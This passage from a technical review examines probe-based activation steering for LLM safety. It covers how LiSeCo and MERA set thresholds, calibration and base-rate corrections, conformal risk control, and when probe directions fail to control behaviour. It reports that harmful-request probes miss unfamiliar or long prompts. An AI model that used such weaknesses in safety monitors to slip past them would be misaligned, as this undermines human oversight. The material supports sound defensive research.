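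Graded labels also calibrate the probe only to the scorer, including the scorer's mistakes, and at best for texts like the training texts.

### Base rates

Calibration also depends on how common toxic text is. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the toxicity probes on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Let π₀ be the share of toxic texts in the training data and π the share in use. By Bayes' rule, a probe that is calibrated on its training data needs the following adjustment:

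true log-odds = probe's logit + ln(π/(1−π)) − ln(π₀/(1−π₀)).

This assumes that only the proportions of toxic and harmless texts change between training and use, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a prevalence shift.

With π₀ = 50%, the last term is zero. If 2% of texts in use are toxic, all log-odds fall by 3.89, so a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance that the text is toxic, and a score of 0.005 means a 0.01% chance. A threshold of about 0.2 would keep the risk at 0.5%, so LiSeCo makes many unnecessary corrections with a threshold of 0.005. If 90% of texts were toxic, as they might be in a tool for rewriting abusive comments, a score of 0.005 would mean a 4.3% chance.

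Low base rates also mean that a larger share of corrections are mistakes. If a probe flags a share D of unsafe cases and a share F of safe ones, the proportion of flagged cases that are unsafe is

πD / (πD + (1−π)F).

The best probe in the study by McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes conversations when it flagged 1% of other conversations. Half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so about 98% of flags would be right. If only 2% of conversations were high-stakes, only 47% of flags would be right. The probe would still miss 57% of high-stakes conversations, because the detection rate doesn't depend on how common they are.

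### Recalibration moves the boundary parallel to itself

Temperature scaling can correct the overconfident probe, and subtracting 3.89 from each logit can correct for the base rate. Platt scaling does both by fitting a slope and a shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. None of these methods changes the direction of the activation correction.

To prove this, let g be any strictly increasing function that turns the probe's score into a recalibrated one, and let α be a threshold that g can reach. The new allowed region consists of the activations with

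g(σ(W·x + b)) ≤ α.

Since g and σ are both increasing, we can undo them one after the other without changing the direction of the inequality. This gives

W·x + b ≤ c′, where c′ = ln(s/(1−s)) and s = g⁻¹(α).

The original region was W·x + b ≤ c. Both boundaries are at right angles to W, so they are parallel, and only the constant has changed. (Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a staircase with flat steps. In that case s is the upper end of the scores that g maps to α or less, and the boundary is still parallel.)

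LiSeCo with a recalibrated probe at threshold α is therefore the same as LiSeCo with the original probe at threshold s. For α = 0.005, the examples above give:

| Problem | Recalibrated logit | Permitted original logit | Equivalent threshold s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits twice too large | z/2 | −10.59 | 0.000025 |
| 2% toxic instead of 50% | z − 3.89 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| Both | z/2 − 3.89 | −2.80 | 0.057 |

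The right threshold could be 200 times stricter than 0.005 or 40 times laxer, and the user can't tell which without data from actual use.

Recalibration can't help if W points in the wrong direction. Suppose the probe has W = (1, 0) and no offset, but the true log-odds are x₁ + x₂. The probe gives the activations (−3, 5) and (−3, −5) the same logit, −3, so every recalibrated probe gives them equal scores. Their true probabilities are 88% and 0.03%. A recalibrated probe could report the correct average probability for activations with a logit of −3, but LiSeCo would still either correct these two by the same amount or leave both unchanged.

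AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, is useful for detecting this problem. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A strictly increasing recalibration preserves that order, so if AUROC falls on new data, no such recalibration can restore it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a large drop of this kind in five probe-based detectors. Their AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. With their original thresholds, the detectors flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%, so a misplaced offset did not cause most of the problem.

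Applying a probe to a different activation can improve how it ranks inputs. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then applied the probe at the end of that instruction. They tested this on 13 benchmarks and three models, always excluding the test dataset from the probe's training data. Average AUROC rose by up to 4 percentage points, which they describe as an improvement in ranking, not recalibration. LiSeCo couldn't directly use this method because the system discards the extra instruction's activations before the model writes its answer, so correcting them wouldn't affect the text.

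### Missed activations receive no correction

If an unsafe activation already has a score of at most α, LiSeCo leaves it unchanged. Lowering α helps only if the new threshold is below that score.

Studies of probes as detectors give an idea of how many unsafe inputs could be missed in this way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation to separate harmful from ordinary prompts. They used models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the classifiers recognised far fewer:

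| Test data | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 98.8–100% |
| HarmBench (harmful, unfamiliar) | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful, unfamiliar) | 0.4–43.4% |
| Dolly (ordinary, unfamiliar) | 79.2–95.2% |

The results ranged widely depending on the model and the training data. One classifier for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but detected none of the HarmBench prompts.

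Wang and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers had learned to detect harmfulness or only the way harmful prompts are phrased. They replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The classifiers identified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A direction learned from such data could reflect how a request is phrased more than how harmful it is.

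These figures overstate what LiSeCo would miss at α = 0.005. The classifiers placed their boundary midway between the two classes, whereas a threshold this low also catches activations that look only slightly suspicious. But it also flags more harmless activations, and the published accuracies don't show how many of the missed prompts it would catch.

Long prompts can also cause misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and chose each probe's detection threshold on short prompts too. They tested the probes on very long prompts, made by combining a request with whole code repositories.

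| Probe | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe failed because averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. If a harmful request raises the logit by 10 on 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, the average rises by only 0.011. LiSeCo avoids this problem because it scores one token at a time. However, LiSeCo's probes use only the last token, and the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues consistently performed poorly when they did the same.

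Both studies also found that better training data can help. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on such prompts from 88% to 1%, though training took 22 times the resources. For the high-stakes probes, 32 examples from the new setting were enough to improve performance noticeably. Retraining can change W, which recalibration can't. The only evidence on how LiSeCo itself handles unfamiliar data comes from language switching, where Gemma often failed on code.

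### Calibration after the correction

Even perfect calibration on ordinary text would not guarantee that the probe's scores are calibrated on corrected text, because it describes only activations that LiSeCo has not changed. An activation whose score LiSeCo has lowered to 0.005 may differ in every other respect from those that scored 0.005 without correction.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the true log-odds of toxic text are (x₁ + x₂)/2. Suppose also that the two entries are always equal in ordinary text. A probe with W = (1, 0) is then perfectly calibrated on ordinary text, because x₁ equals the true log-odds there. For α = 0.005, LiSeCo moves the activation (3, 3) to (−5.29, 3). The probe's score is now 0.005, but the true probability of toxic text is 24% (log-odds of −1.15).

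A probe with W = (0.5, 0.5) would give the same scores on ordinary text. With this probe, LiSeCo would move the activation to (−5.29, −5.29), where the true probability is 0.5%. No amount of validation data from ordinary text can distinguish the two probes, because they differ only on activations that don't occur without an intervention.

Effective interventions seem to produce unusual activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for a task with the activation the model produces when it performs the task. Transplanting the natural activation at the one steered layer and adding a steering vector of similar size both had almost no effect on the answer. Only the much larger vectors that researchers normally use changed it. The paper studied a different kind of steering from LiSeCo's, but its results suggest that a correction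 can succeed without making the activation resemble a naturally safe one.

The user has to count failures in the text generated after correction, because the probe's own scores can't reveal that it is poorly calibrated. *RAPTOR* (2026), for instance, measures success only by those scores. It uses a closed-form formula to steer activations until the probe's probability is at most 0.0001 or at least 0.9999, and counts reaching that range as success.

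### How many texts one has to check

If the true failure rate is q, the probability that n independent texts all pass is (1−q)ⁿ. For q = 0.5% and n = 600, this is 4.9%. So if all 600 texts pass, the user can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Texts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.000001% | about 300 million |

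*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gets the same 59 for a related problem, setting an alarm threshold that triggers on at most 5% of harmless cases. The last row is for the 10⁻⁸ threshold that Michaelov and colleagues used for language switching, a probability so small that nobody is likely to check it by counting texts.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5% takes 598 texts if none fail and about 950 if one does. The texts must also be independent, so sixty continuations of each of ten prompts don't count as 600 trials. If the user tests several thresholds and keeps one that had no failures, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. With ten candidates, the user can instead require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes 1,057 texts per threshold, or choose the threshold on one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set.

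### Choosing the threshold from the output

The user can also start from an acceptable failure rate r and look for the threshold that achieves it. Conformal risk control is one method for doing this, and it needs no assumption that the probe is calibrated. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the method applies to any setting that a user can make more cautious. For LiSeCo, it could work as follows:

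1. Collect n prompts like those the model will receive.
2. For each of several values of α, let the model continue every prompt with the corrections in place, and let an external scorer count the failures k.
3. Choose the largest α for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r.

With r = 0.5% and 999 prompts, the user could accept up to four failures and still be guaranteed that the next text fails with probability at most r.

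The proof starts with a user who already knows how the next prompt will turn out. This user could choose the least strict threshold that keeps the share of failures among all n + 1 prompts within r. The next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so under this threshold it fails with probability at most r. The threshold chosen in step 3 is at least as strict, because the formula counts the next prompt as a failure in advance. A stricter threshold can't cause new failures, so the same bound applies.

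The last step is an assumption, and it may be false for LiSeCo. Average toxicity fell steadily as α decreased, but an individual prompt could have a harmless continuation at 0.05 and a toxic one at 0.01. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix, which in this case would count a prompt as a failure at a given threshold if it fails there or at any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but may lead to a stricter threshold than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the chosen setting to be stable, meaning that adding one example changes it little.

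The theorem also requires a setting cautious enough to meet the limit for every prompt. LiSeCo has no such setting, since some texts remained toxic even at extreme thresholds. The user could add one by having the system return a fixed refusal when no value of α meets the limit. A poor probe would then cause many refusals or damaged texts, but the limit on failures would still hold.

The most demanding assumption is exchangeability: the calibration prompts and the next prompt were equally likely to come in any order. This holds if they are random draws from the same source. It fails if users start asking about new subjects, write longer prompts, or change their wording to get around the system. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that practical settings may violate the assumption. If only the mix of prompts changes, giving some calibration prompts more weight can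 help. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that reweighting works only if the calibration data cover all the types of input that occur in use and the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Kramár and colleagues also set the thresholds for their Gemini probes from measured errors, but they used short prompts, and the thresholds transferred badly to other prompts.

The guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence bound. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it holds on average over both the random choice of calibration data and the new case, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a failure rate above r. For r = 0.5%, 199 prompts without a failure satisfy the formula, but that result is also compatible with a true failure rate of 1.5% at 95% confidence.

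The overall rate of toxic text is an average over prompts. If 2% of prompts led to toxic text a quarter of the time and the others never did, the overall rate would be 0.5%. A user concerned about one group, such as people who write about their mental health, needs a separate calibration set for that group.

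## MERA: calibrating when to correct and when to abstain

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA). Like conformal risk control, MERA chooses its threshold by measuring what the model does after correction. The threshold must make the model more accurate than it was before correction, rather than keep failures below a limit. If no such threshold is found, MERA turns the correction off.

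### What the probe predicts

MERA's probe estimates how wrong the model's answer will be. Hedström and colleagues use tasks with a short list of allowed answers, such as classifying a text message as "spam" or "ham" (not spam). The error is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer, after rescaling the probabilities of the allowed answers to sum to 1. If the model gives "ham" a probability of 0.6 and "spam" 0.2, and the correct answer is "ham", the error is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25.

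For each task and layer, they fit a linear regression to about 3,000 labelled examples, using the activation at the answer token. The regression has no offset and no sigmoid, so the predicted error is simply W·x and can fall below 0 or above 1. MERA then solves a familiar problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to W·(x + θ) ≤ α.

If W·x is at most α, the correction is zero. Otherwise it is

θ = ((α − W·x)/‖W‖²) W.

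This is LiSeCo's formula with α as the target instead of the permitted logit ln(α/(1−α)), and the same proof applies. For example, if W = (0.3, 0.4) and x = (1, 0.5), the predicted error is 0.5. For α = 0.2, the correction is −1.2 · W = (−0.36, −0.48), which moves the activation to (0.64, 0.02) and lowers the predicted error to 0.2.

The paper also writes the correction as λW with λ = max(0, (α − W·x)/‖W‖²), but the sign convention is wrong, and the maximum should be a minimum. In the example the fraction is −1.2, so the maximum would make λ 0 and MERA would do nothing. An activation with a predicted error of 0.1 would get λ = 0.4, which raises its predicted error to 0.2.

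MERA uses one threshold for all layers and corrects every token, including those in the prompt. This worked better than correcting only the generated tokens or only the layer with the best probe.

### Choosing the threshold

Hedström and colleagues set aside 250 labelled examples per task for calibration, or 210 for exam questions. These are separate from the probe's training data. The procedure is as follows:

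1. Measure the model's accuracy on the calibration examples without any correction.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts to get K = 10 candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, run the model again with the corrections in place and record the gain in accuracy.
4. Discard every candidate whose gain is at most ε + b, where ε is the smallest improvement the user cares about and b is a safety margin.
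5. Use the remaining candidate with the largest gain. If none remains, switch off the correction for the whole task.

MERA therefore abstains from correcting an individual activation if its predicted error is low enough, as LiSeCo does, and from correcting any activation in the task if no threshold passes step 4.

The margin allows for luck. With N calibration examples and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

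b = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)).

Suppose a user tests three thresholds on 1,000 examples with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0. The margin is √(ln(600)/2000), or 5.7 percentage points. Without correction, the model gets 600 answers right.

| Threshold | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 110 | 68% | 8 points |
| 0.4 | 150 | 40 | 71% | 11 points |
| 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 64% | 4 points |

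The threshold of 0.6 fails because its gain is below the margin. MERA uses 0.4 because it has the larger gain of the other two. With only 250 examples and the same percentages, the margin would be 11.3 points and MERA would abstain.

As with conformal risk control, choosing the threshold doesn't require a calibrated probe. Corrections based on a probe with random weights would probably not improve accuracy at any threshold, so MERA would nearly always abstain.

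### What the guarantee bounds

The abstract describes MERA as "provably improving performance or abstaining when no confident correction is possible". The formula for this claim in the main text refers to the gain on the calibration set, but that gain exceeds ε automatically, because step 4 requires it. The proof in the appendix is about the expected gain on new examples. The claim it aims to prove is this:

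If the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs MERA is used on, then with probability at least 1 − δ, MERA either abstains or chooses a threshold whose expected gain in accuracy exceeds ε.

The probability is over the choice of calibration examples. If many users each drew their own calibration set for the same task, at most a fraction δ of them would get a correction that doesn't help. With δ = 0.01, this doesn't mean that 99% of the corrections in use help, because if no threshold could improve the task, the few users whose calibration sets led them to adopt one would all have corrections that don't help.

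The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. An average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than b with probability at most 2exp(−2Nb²). Adding this up over K candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula for b. The bound then covers all candidates at once, so MERA can pick the best of them afterwards.

However, the published margin is calculated for values between 0 and 1, while each example's change in accuracy can range from −1 to 1. The change is +1 if the correction fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one, and 0 otherwise. This range is twice as wide, so the margin must be twice as large. For ten thresholds, 250 examples and δ = 0.01, it should be 24.7 points instead of 12.3. With the published margin, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound above 1 on the probability of a wrong choice, so it provides no guarantee.

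The actual risk is usually much lower, because most corrections leave many answers unchanged, which makes the gain vary less from sample to sample. The worst case is a correction that turns every right answer wrong and every wrong one right. If the model is right half the time, this correction has an expected gain of zero, but a single threshold would still pass the published margin about 2.5% of the time. The rule is supposed to limit this to 0.1% per threshold.

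Doubling the margin repairs the proof but makes the test require more data than necessary. In the example above, the doubled margin would be 11.3 points, and MERA would reject all three thresholds. Yet the threshold of 0.4 fixed 150 answers and broke only 40, which would be practically impossible if fixing and breaking were equally likely. A sign test, which compares only these two counts, would easily accept that threshold. Hedström and colleagues allow any valid bound in place of theirs, and also suggest choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration data and verifying it on the other.

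Even a correct version of the guarantee covers only the average, so the chosen threshold may still make some correct answers wrong. With ε = 0, any improvement counts, however small. Hedström and colleagues also acknowledge that steering for one task could damage the model's other abilities, which the calibration examples don't measure.

### Results on five tasks

The MERA paper tested three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The tasks were spam detection, yes/no questions about financial headlines, the sentiment of financial texts, and two sets of exam questions from MMLU. The paper took the model's answer either from the probabilities right after the prompt or from the first allowed answer in freely generated text.

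The MERA paper measures how steering changes accuracy with Steering Performance Impact (SPI). If accuracy rises, SPI is the share of the possible improvement achieved, so going from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. If accuracy falls, SPI is minus the share of the original accuracy lost, so going from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

MERA improved accuracy in 24 of the 60 combinations of model, task and way of reading the answer. In 34 the SPI was zero, and in two it was −0.01. Most of the zeros were on exam questions, where only one model improved on each set. (A separate table of raw accuracy changes disagrees in places, with losses of up to 4 points on yes/no questions where SPI is zero.)

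The baselines were much less reliable. Fixed steering along the weights of a logistic classifier reached an SPI of 0.88 for spam detection on the base version of Llama, but −1.00 when the model answered in free text, because accuracy fell to zero. Adding "Think before you answer." to the prompt raised SPI to 0.79 on the same model and lowered it to −0.79 on the instruction-tuned version. MERA also made steering along other directions safer. On yes/no questions with Llama, it raised the SPI of the difference-in-means direction from −0.05 to 0.52. But with the logistic classifier's direction, MERA found an improvement in only six of the 60 combinations.

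None of the fixed methods could abstain. Someone could choose a fixed vector's strength on the same calibration data and switch the vector off if no strength helped. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of MERA's advantage comes from its formula and how much from its abstention rule.

The largest gains are also less impressive than they look. The next table compares MERA's accuracy, calculated from the published SPI, with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. It uses the answers read right after the prompt.

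| Task and models | Always the most common answer | Before MERA | With MERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, all six models | 67.5% | 33–64% | 66–70% |
| Spam, three models with gains | 86.4% | 11–36% | 88–89% |
| Sentiment, Gemma base | 55.3% | 12% | 55% |
| Sentiment, Qwen instruction-tuned | 55.3% | 7% | 72% |
| High-school exams, Llama instruction-tuned | 30.7% | 20% | 46% |

In the first three rows, accuracy ends up close to the share of the most common answer. For spam, the match may be even closer than the table shows. Several uncorrected models scored exactly 10.8% and one scored 89.2%, which is what would happen if each model gave the same answer to every message. MERA may therefore have mostly switched these models from one default answer to another, without making them better at telling the cases apart. We can't confirm this from accuracy alone, but such a switch can't explain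 the improvements in the last two rows.

This wouldn't violate the guarantee, because accuracy did rise. But the guarantee is only as useful as the performance measure behind it. For tasks with unbalanced answers, Hedström and colleagues suggest trying the F1 score, which depends on performance within each class.

The experiments also don't seem to follow the published rule everywhere. The instruction-tuned Gemma classified sentiment with 90% accuracy before correction, so correction could add at most 10 points on such data, and MERA should have abstained under a margin of 12.3 points. But the paper reports a gain of about 2 points. Unless the model did noticeably worse on the calibration examples, the actual margin must have been smaller.

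### When the calibration data do not resemble use

The guarantee no longer applies if the inputs change after calibration. Suppose a correction raises accuracy by 20 points on messages from businesses but lowers it by 10 on messages between friends. If 80% of the calibration messages come from businesses, the average gain is 14 points and MERA adopts the correction. If only 10% of the messages in actual use come from businesses, the correction lowers average accuracy by 7 points. The probe's predicted errors would still be within the limit for every message, so they would not reveal the drop.

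*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what can go wrong when a threshold calibrated on one task is used on others. Its own method applies the strongest shift that keeps an activation within the usual range for the desired behaviour. For comparison, Vogels and colleagues applied MERA's formula to other tasks using difference-in-means directions and a threshold calibrated only on spam detection. Since each task has its own direction, the same threshold on W·x can be strict for one task and lax for another.

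On tasks with one-token answers, this version of MERA still had a higher average SPI than fixed steering on five of six models. But some losses were large, including an SPI of −0.83 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on questions about cooperating with other AI systems. In an open-ended task about refusing requests, SPI was −1.00 on both Llama models, where a fixed vector at strength 1 achieved 0.73 and 0.75. The generated texts also became incoherent, with a perplexity of 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.0 for the fixed vector.

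Vogels and colleagues attribute these failures to large corrections that accumulate over many tokens. The borrowed threshold probably contributed too, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. It also didn't test MERA's guarantee, which requires recalibrating for each task. Recalibrating might have led MERA to abstain.

### A direct comparison on toxicity

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) objects that MERA works only for steering along a probe's direction and can't regulate methods such as LinEAS. DSAS can be combined with any of these methods. It multiplies the change they would make by a probe's score between 0 and 1, so the change fades gradually instead of stopping at a threshold.

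The second objection is that MERA treats the desired outputs and the inputs it should leave alone as the same group. This is reasonable for toxicity, where both groups consist of harmless text. But if the desired output is a refusal, a probe trained to separate banned requests from refusals may also flag a harmless story because it doesn't look like a refusal. Training the probe on banned requests against ordinary text would solve that problem, but MERA would then steer towards ordinary text rather than refusals, since the same weights determine when to correct and in which direction. DSAS uses separate data for these two decisions.

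The paper also compares methods, using for each the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3% relative to the original model. Toxicity scores are percentages, measured on prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
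| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference-in-means with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The experiment varied α directly and did not use MERA's abstention rule, so it tests only the formula. With a toxicity classifier and a threshold on its logit, that formula is the same as LiSeCo's, so the table is also useful evidence about LiSeCo. However, these probes were trained on only a few dozen sentences, far fewer than LiSeCo's probes were.

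Adjusting the strength to each activation helped, since MERA beat ITI's constant strength on all three models. But a fixed difference-in-means vector did about as well as MERA, so direction mattered as much as strength.

### Two guarantees side by side

| | LiSeCo | MERA |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded quantity | Probe score after correction | Expected gain in accuracy |
| Scope | Every input, at each corrected layer | Average over inputs like the calibration data |
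| Chance of failure | None, apart from rounding | At most δ, with a valid margin |
| Labelled data needed for the proof | None | Independent examples from actual use |
| With a useless probe | Still holds | Usually leads to abstention |

MERA provides both guarantees when it corrects activations, because its formula keeps the predicted error at or below α for every input. If it abstains from a whole task, it leaves the model unchanged, so the limit on the probe score is no longer guaranteed.

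Abstaining is sensible for a spam filter, where an unhelpful correction can only do harm. It is less reassuring for toxicity, since it would leave a toxic model toxic. MERA's guarantee covers only improvement, so the corrected model may still perform unacceptably. For example, its one success on the professional exam questions raised accuracy from 20% to 28%, when guessing among four answers gives 25%. A user who needs to limit the failure rate itself needs a method such as conformal risk control.

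## When a probe's direction predicts but does not control

Recalibrating a probe, or choosing its threshold as MERA does, changes how far a correction moves an activation but not in which direction, so neither will help if the direction is wrong.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records how toxic the text has been so far, and the second determines how toxic the next words will be. In ordinary text the two are always equal, so a probe with W = (3, 0) and no offset predicts the toxicity of the next words as well as any probe could, even though it gives the second entry no weight. For α = 0.1, LiSeCo moves the activation (2, 2) to (−0.73, 2). The probe's score falls from 0.998 to 0.1, but the model writes what it would have written anyway, because the first entry correlates with the toxicity of the next words but doesn't cause it.

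A correction that also changed the second entry would work. If toxic texts average (2, 2) and harmless ones (−2, −2), the difference in means points along (1, 1). Moving along that line until the probe's score is 0.1 leads to (−0.73, −0.73), which lowers the second entry, the one that matters. But this correction is 41% longer than LiSeCo's, so LiSeCo never makes it.

### Medical errors that steering did not fix

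In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) looked for such a gap in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical exam questions. Liu targeted "overthinking errors", which are wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. These errors should be good candidates for steering, since the model can evidently answer the questions.

A probe on the finished answer distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, not much better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other", and it identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. Distinguishing overthinking errors from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then steered the model on a test set of 1,273 questions.

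| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared direction from wrong to correct answers ("uniform" steering) | −12.1 points |
| Separate direction for each type of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Direction of the probe for correct answers against overthinking | +1.5 |
| Learned nonlinear change | +2.8 |

The gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant, and a stronger push produced a loss of 3.8 points. Liu estimates that each test had only about 20% power, so a single null result is weak evidence that steering has no effect. None of the 29 configurations of fixed steering produced a reliable gain, but they used largely the same questions and related vectors, so they don't count as 29 independent tests.

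Several controls rule out simple explanations. When Liu used the same code to add a refusal direction, the model's refusals rose from 4 to 9 of 50 borderline prompts. Steering did more harm at the sampling temperature Liu had used to collect the training answers. The vectors also changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the conditions that Liu examined in full, but they broke more answers than they fixed.

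This differs from the two-entry example, where the correction did nothing. Liu also removed the overthinking direction from the activations, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. In a smaller test, removing ten random directions one at a time raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use the overthinking direction, or something that overlaps with it, to answer questions correctly. Liu found that 88% of the direction was common to all three types of error, so pushing activations along it could easily disturb the reasoning that the push was supposed to repair.

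For the learned intervention, Liu trained a small neural network to move the activations of overthinking errors towards the average activation of correct answers. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104. This suggests that changes that depend on the activation in a more complicated way can do better, but the evidence is thin because accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, a wider range than the gain.

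The study is only indirect evidence about LiSeCo, because nearly all of it tested fixed steering, which has no threshold to protect answers that were already correct. Removing a direction is closer to LiSeCo because it makes the smallest change that sets a weighted sum to zero, but it also has no range in which it leaves the activation unchanged.

Liu ran one small test, on 300 questions, that steered only when a probe gave the answer a low chance of being correct. Fixed steering lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the best versions with the probe left it about unchanged, possibly in part because Liu had trained the probe on finished answers. Applied to unfinished ones, the probe gave 93% of tokens a less than even chance of leading to a correct answer, so it almost always triggered steering. LiSeCo's probes are also trained on complete texts and face a similar mismatch.

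### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions between a probe and the difference in means. Write Δμ for this difference and Σ for the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each entry varies among texts of the same class and how the entries vary together. Their directions are proportional to

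(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction is Δμ. As λ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. This improves the probe, because differences within a class make the classes harder to tell apart.

The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A stronger push nearly always has a bigger effect, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

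Probing worked best when λ was about equal to τ, the average within-class variance per entry. The AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best with directions much closer to Δμ, where λ was 10 to 316 times τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best probes in 59 of 60 cases.

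Geometry explains most of this. The good probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so most of a push along them was at right angles to it. Pushes along the probes also disturbed neutral text less, so they could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect, but this wasn't enough to compensate for the poor alignment. If only the part of the push along Δμ mattered, the direction at λ = τ should have had 38% of the effect of Δμ on truthfulness in Llama, but it had 21%. For Qwen the predicted effect was 33% and the measured effect was 25%. For Gemma they were 33% and 64%, so the explanation is incomplete.

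Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from a formula instead of training them by logistic regression, and they added each vector at a strength proportional to the activation's length. LiSeCo differs on both points, but their result still matters for it because LiSeCo always moves along the probe's direction. Δμ is not always better, since Liu's most damaging vector was itself a difference in means.

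### The shortest correction under another measure of length

LiSeCo moves along W because it measures length in the ordinary Euclidean way. Suppose the user instead wants to minimise θᵀMθ, where M is any symmetric matrix that makes this quantity positive for every nonzero θ. For an activation with logit z above the permitted logit c, the Lagrangian is

θᵀMθ + λ(z + W·θ − c),

where λ is now the multiplier. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2Mθ + λW = 0, so θ is a multiple of M⁻¹W. The corrected logit has to equal c, which fixes the multiple:

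θ = ((c − z)/(WᵀM⁻¹W)) M⁻¹W.

The problem is still convex, so this is the optimum. When M = I, it is LiSeCo's formula. *FishBack* (2026) states the same rule for a required change in a concept, and its rule also gives the step along W when M = I.

Now suppose that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ. The true log-odds are then linear in the activation, and the ideal probe has the weights W = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Choosing M = Σ⁻¹ gives M⁻¹W = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, and the correction becomes

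θ = ((c − z)/(W·Δμ)) Δμ.

When distance is measured in within-class standard deviations, the smallest correction points along the difference in means. A given change counts as smaller in directions where texts of the same class differ more. Sadeghi and Becker give an identity showing that the covariance of all activations together gives the same direction, so the measure itself needs no labels.

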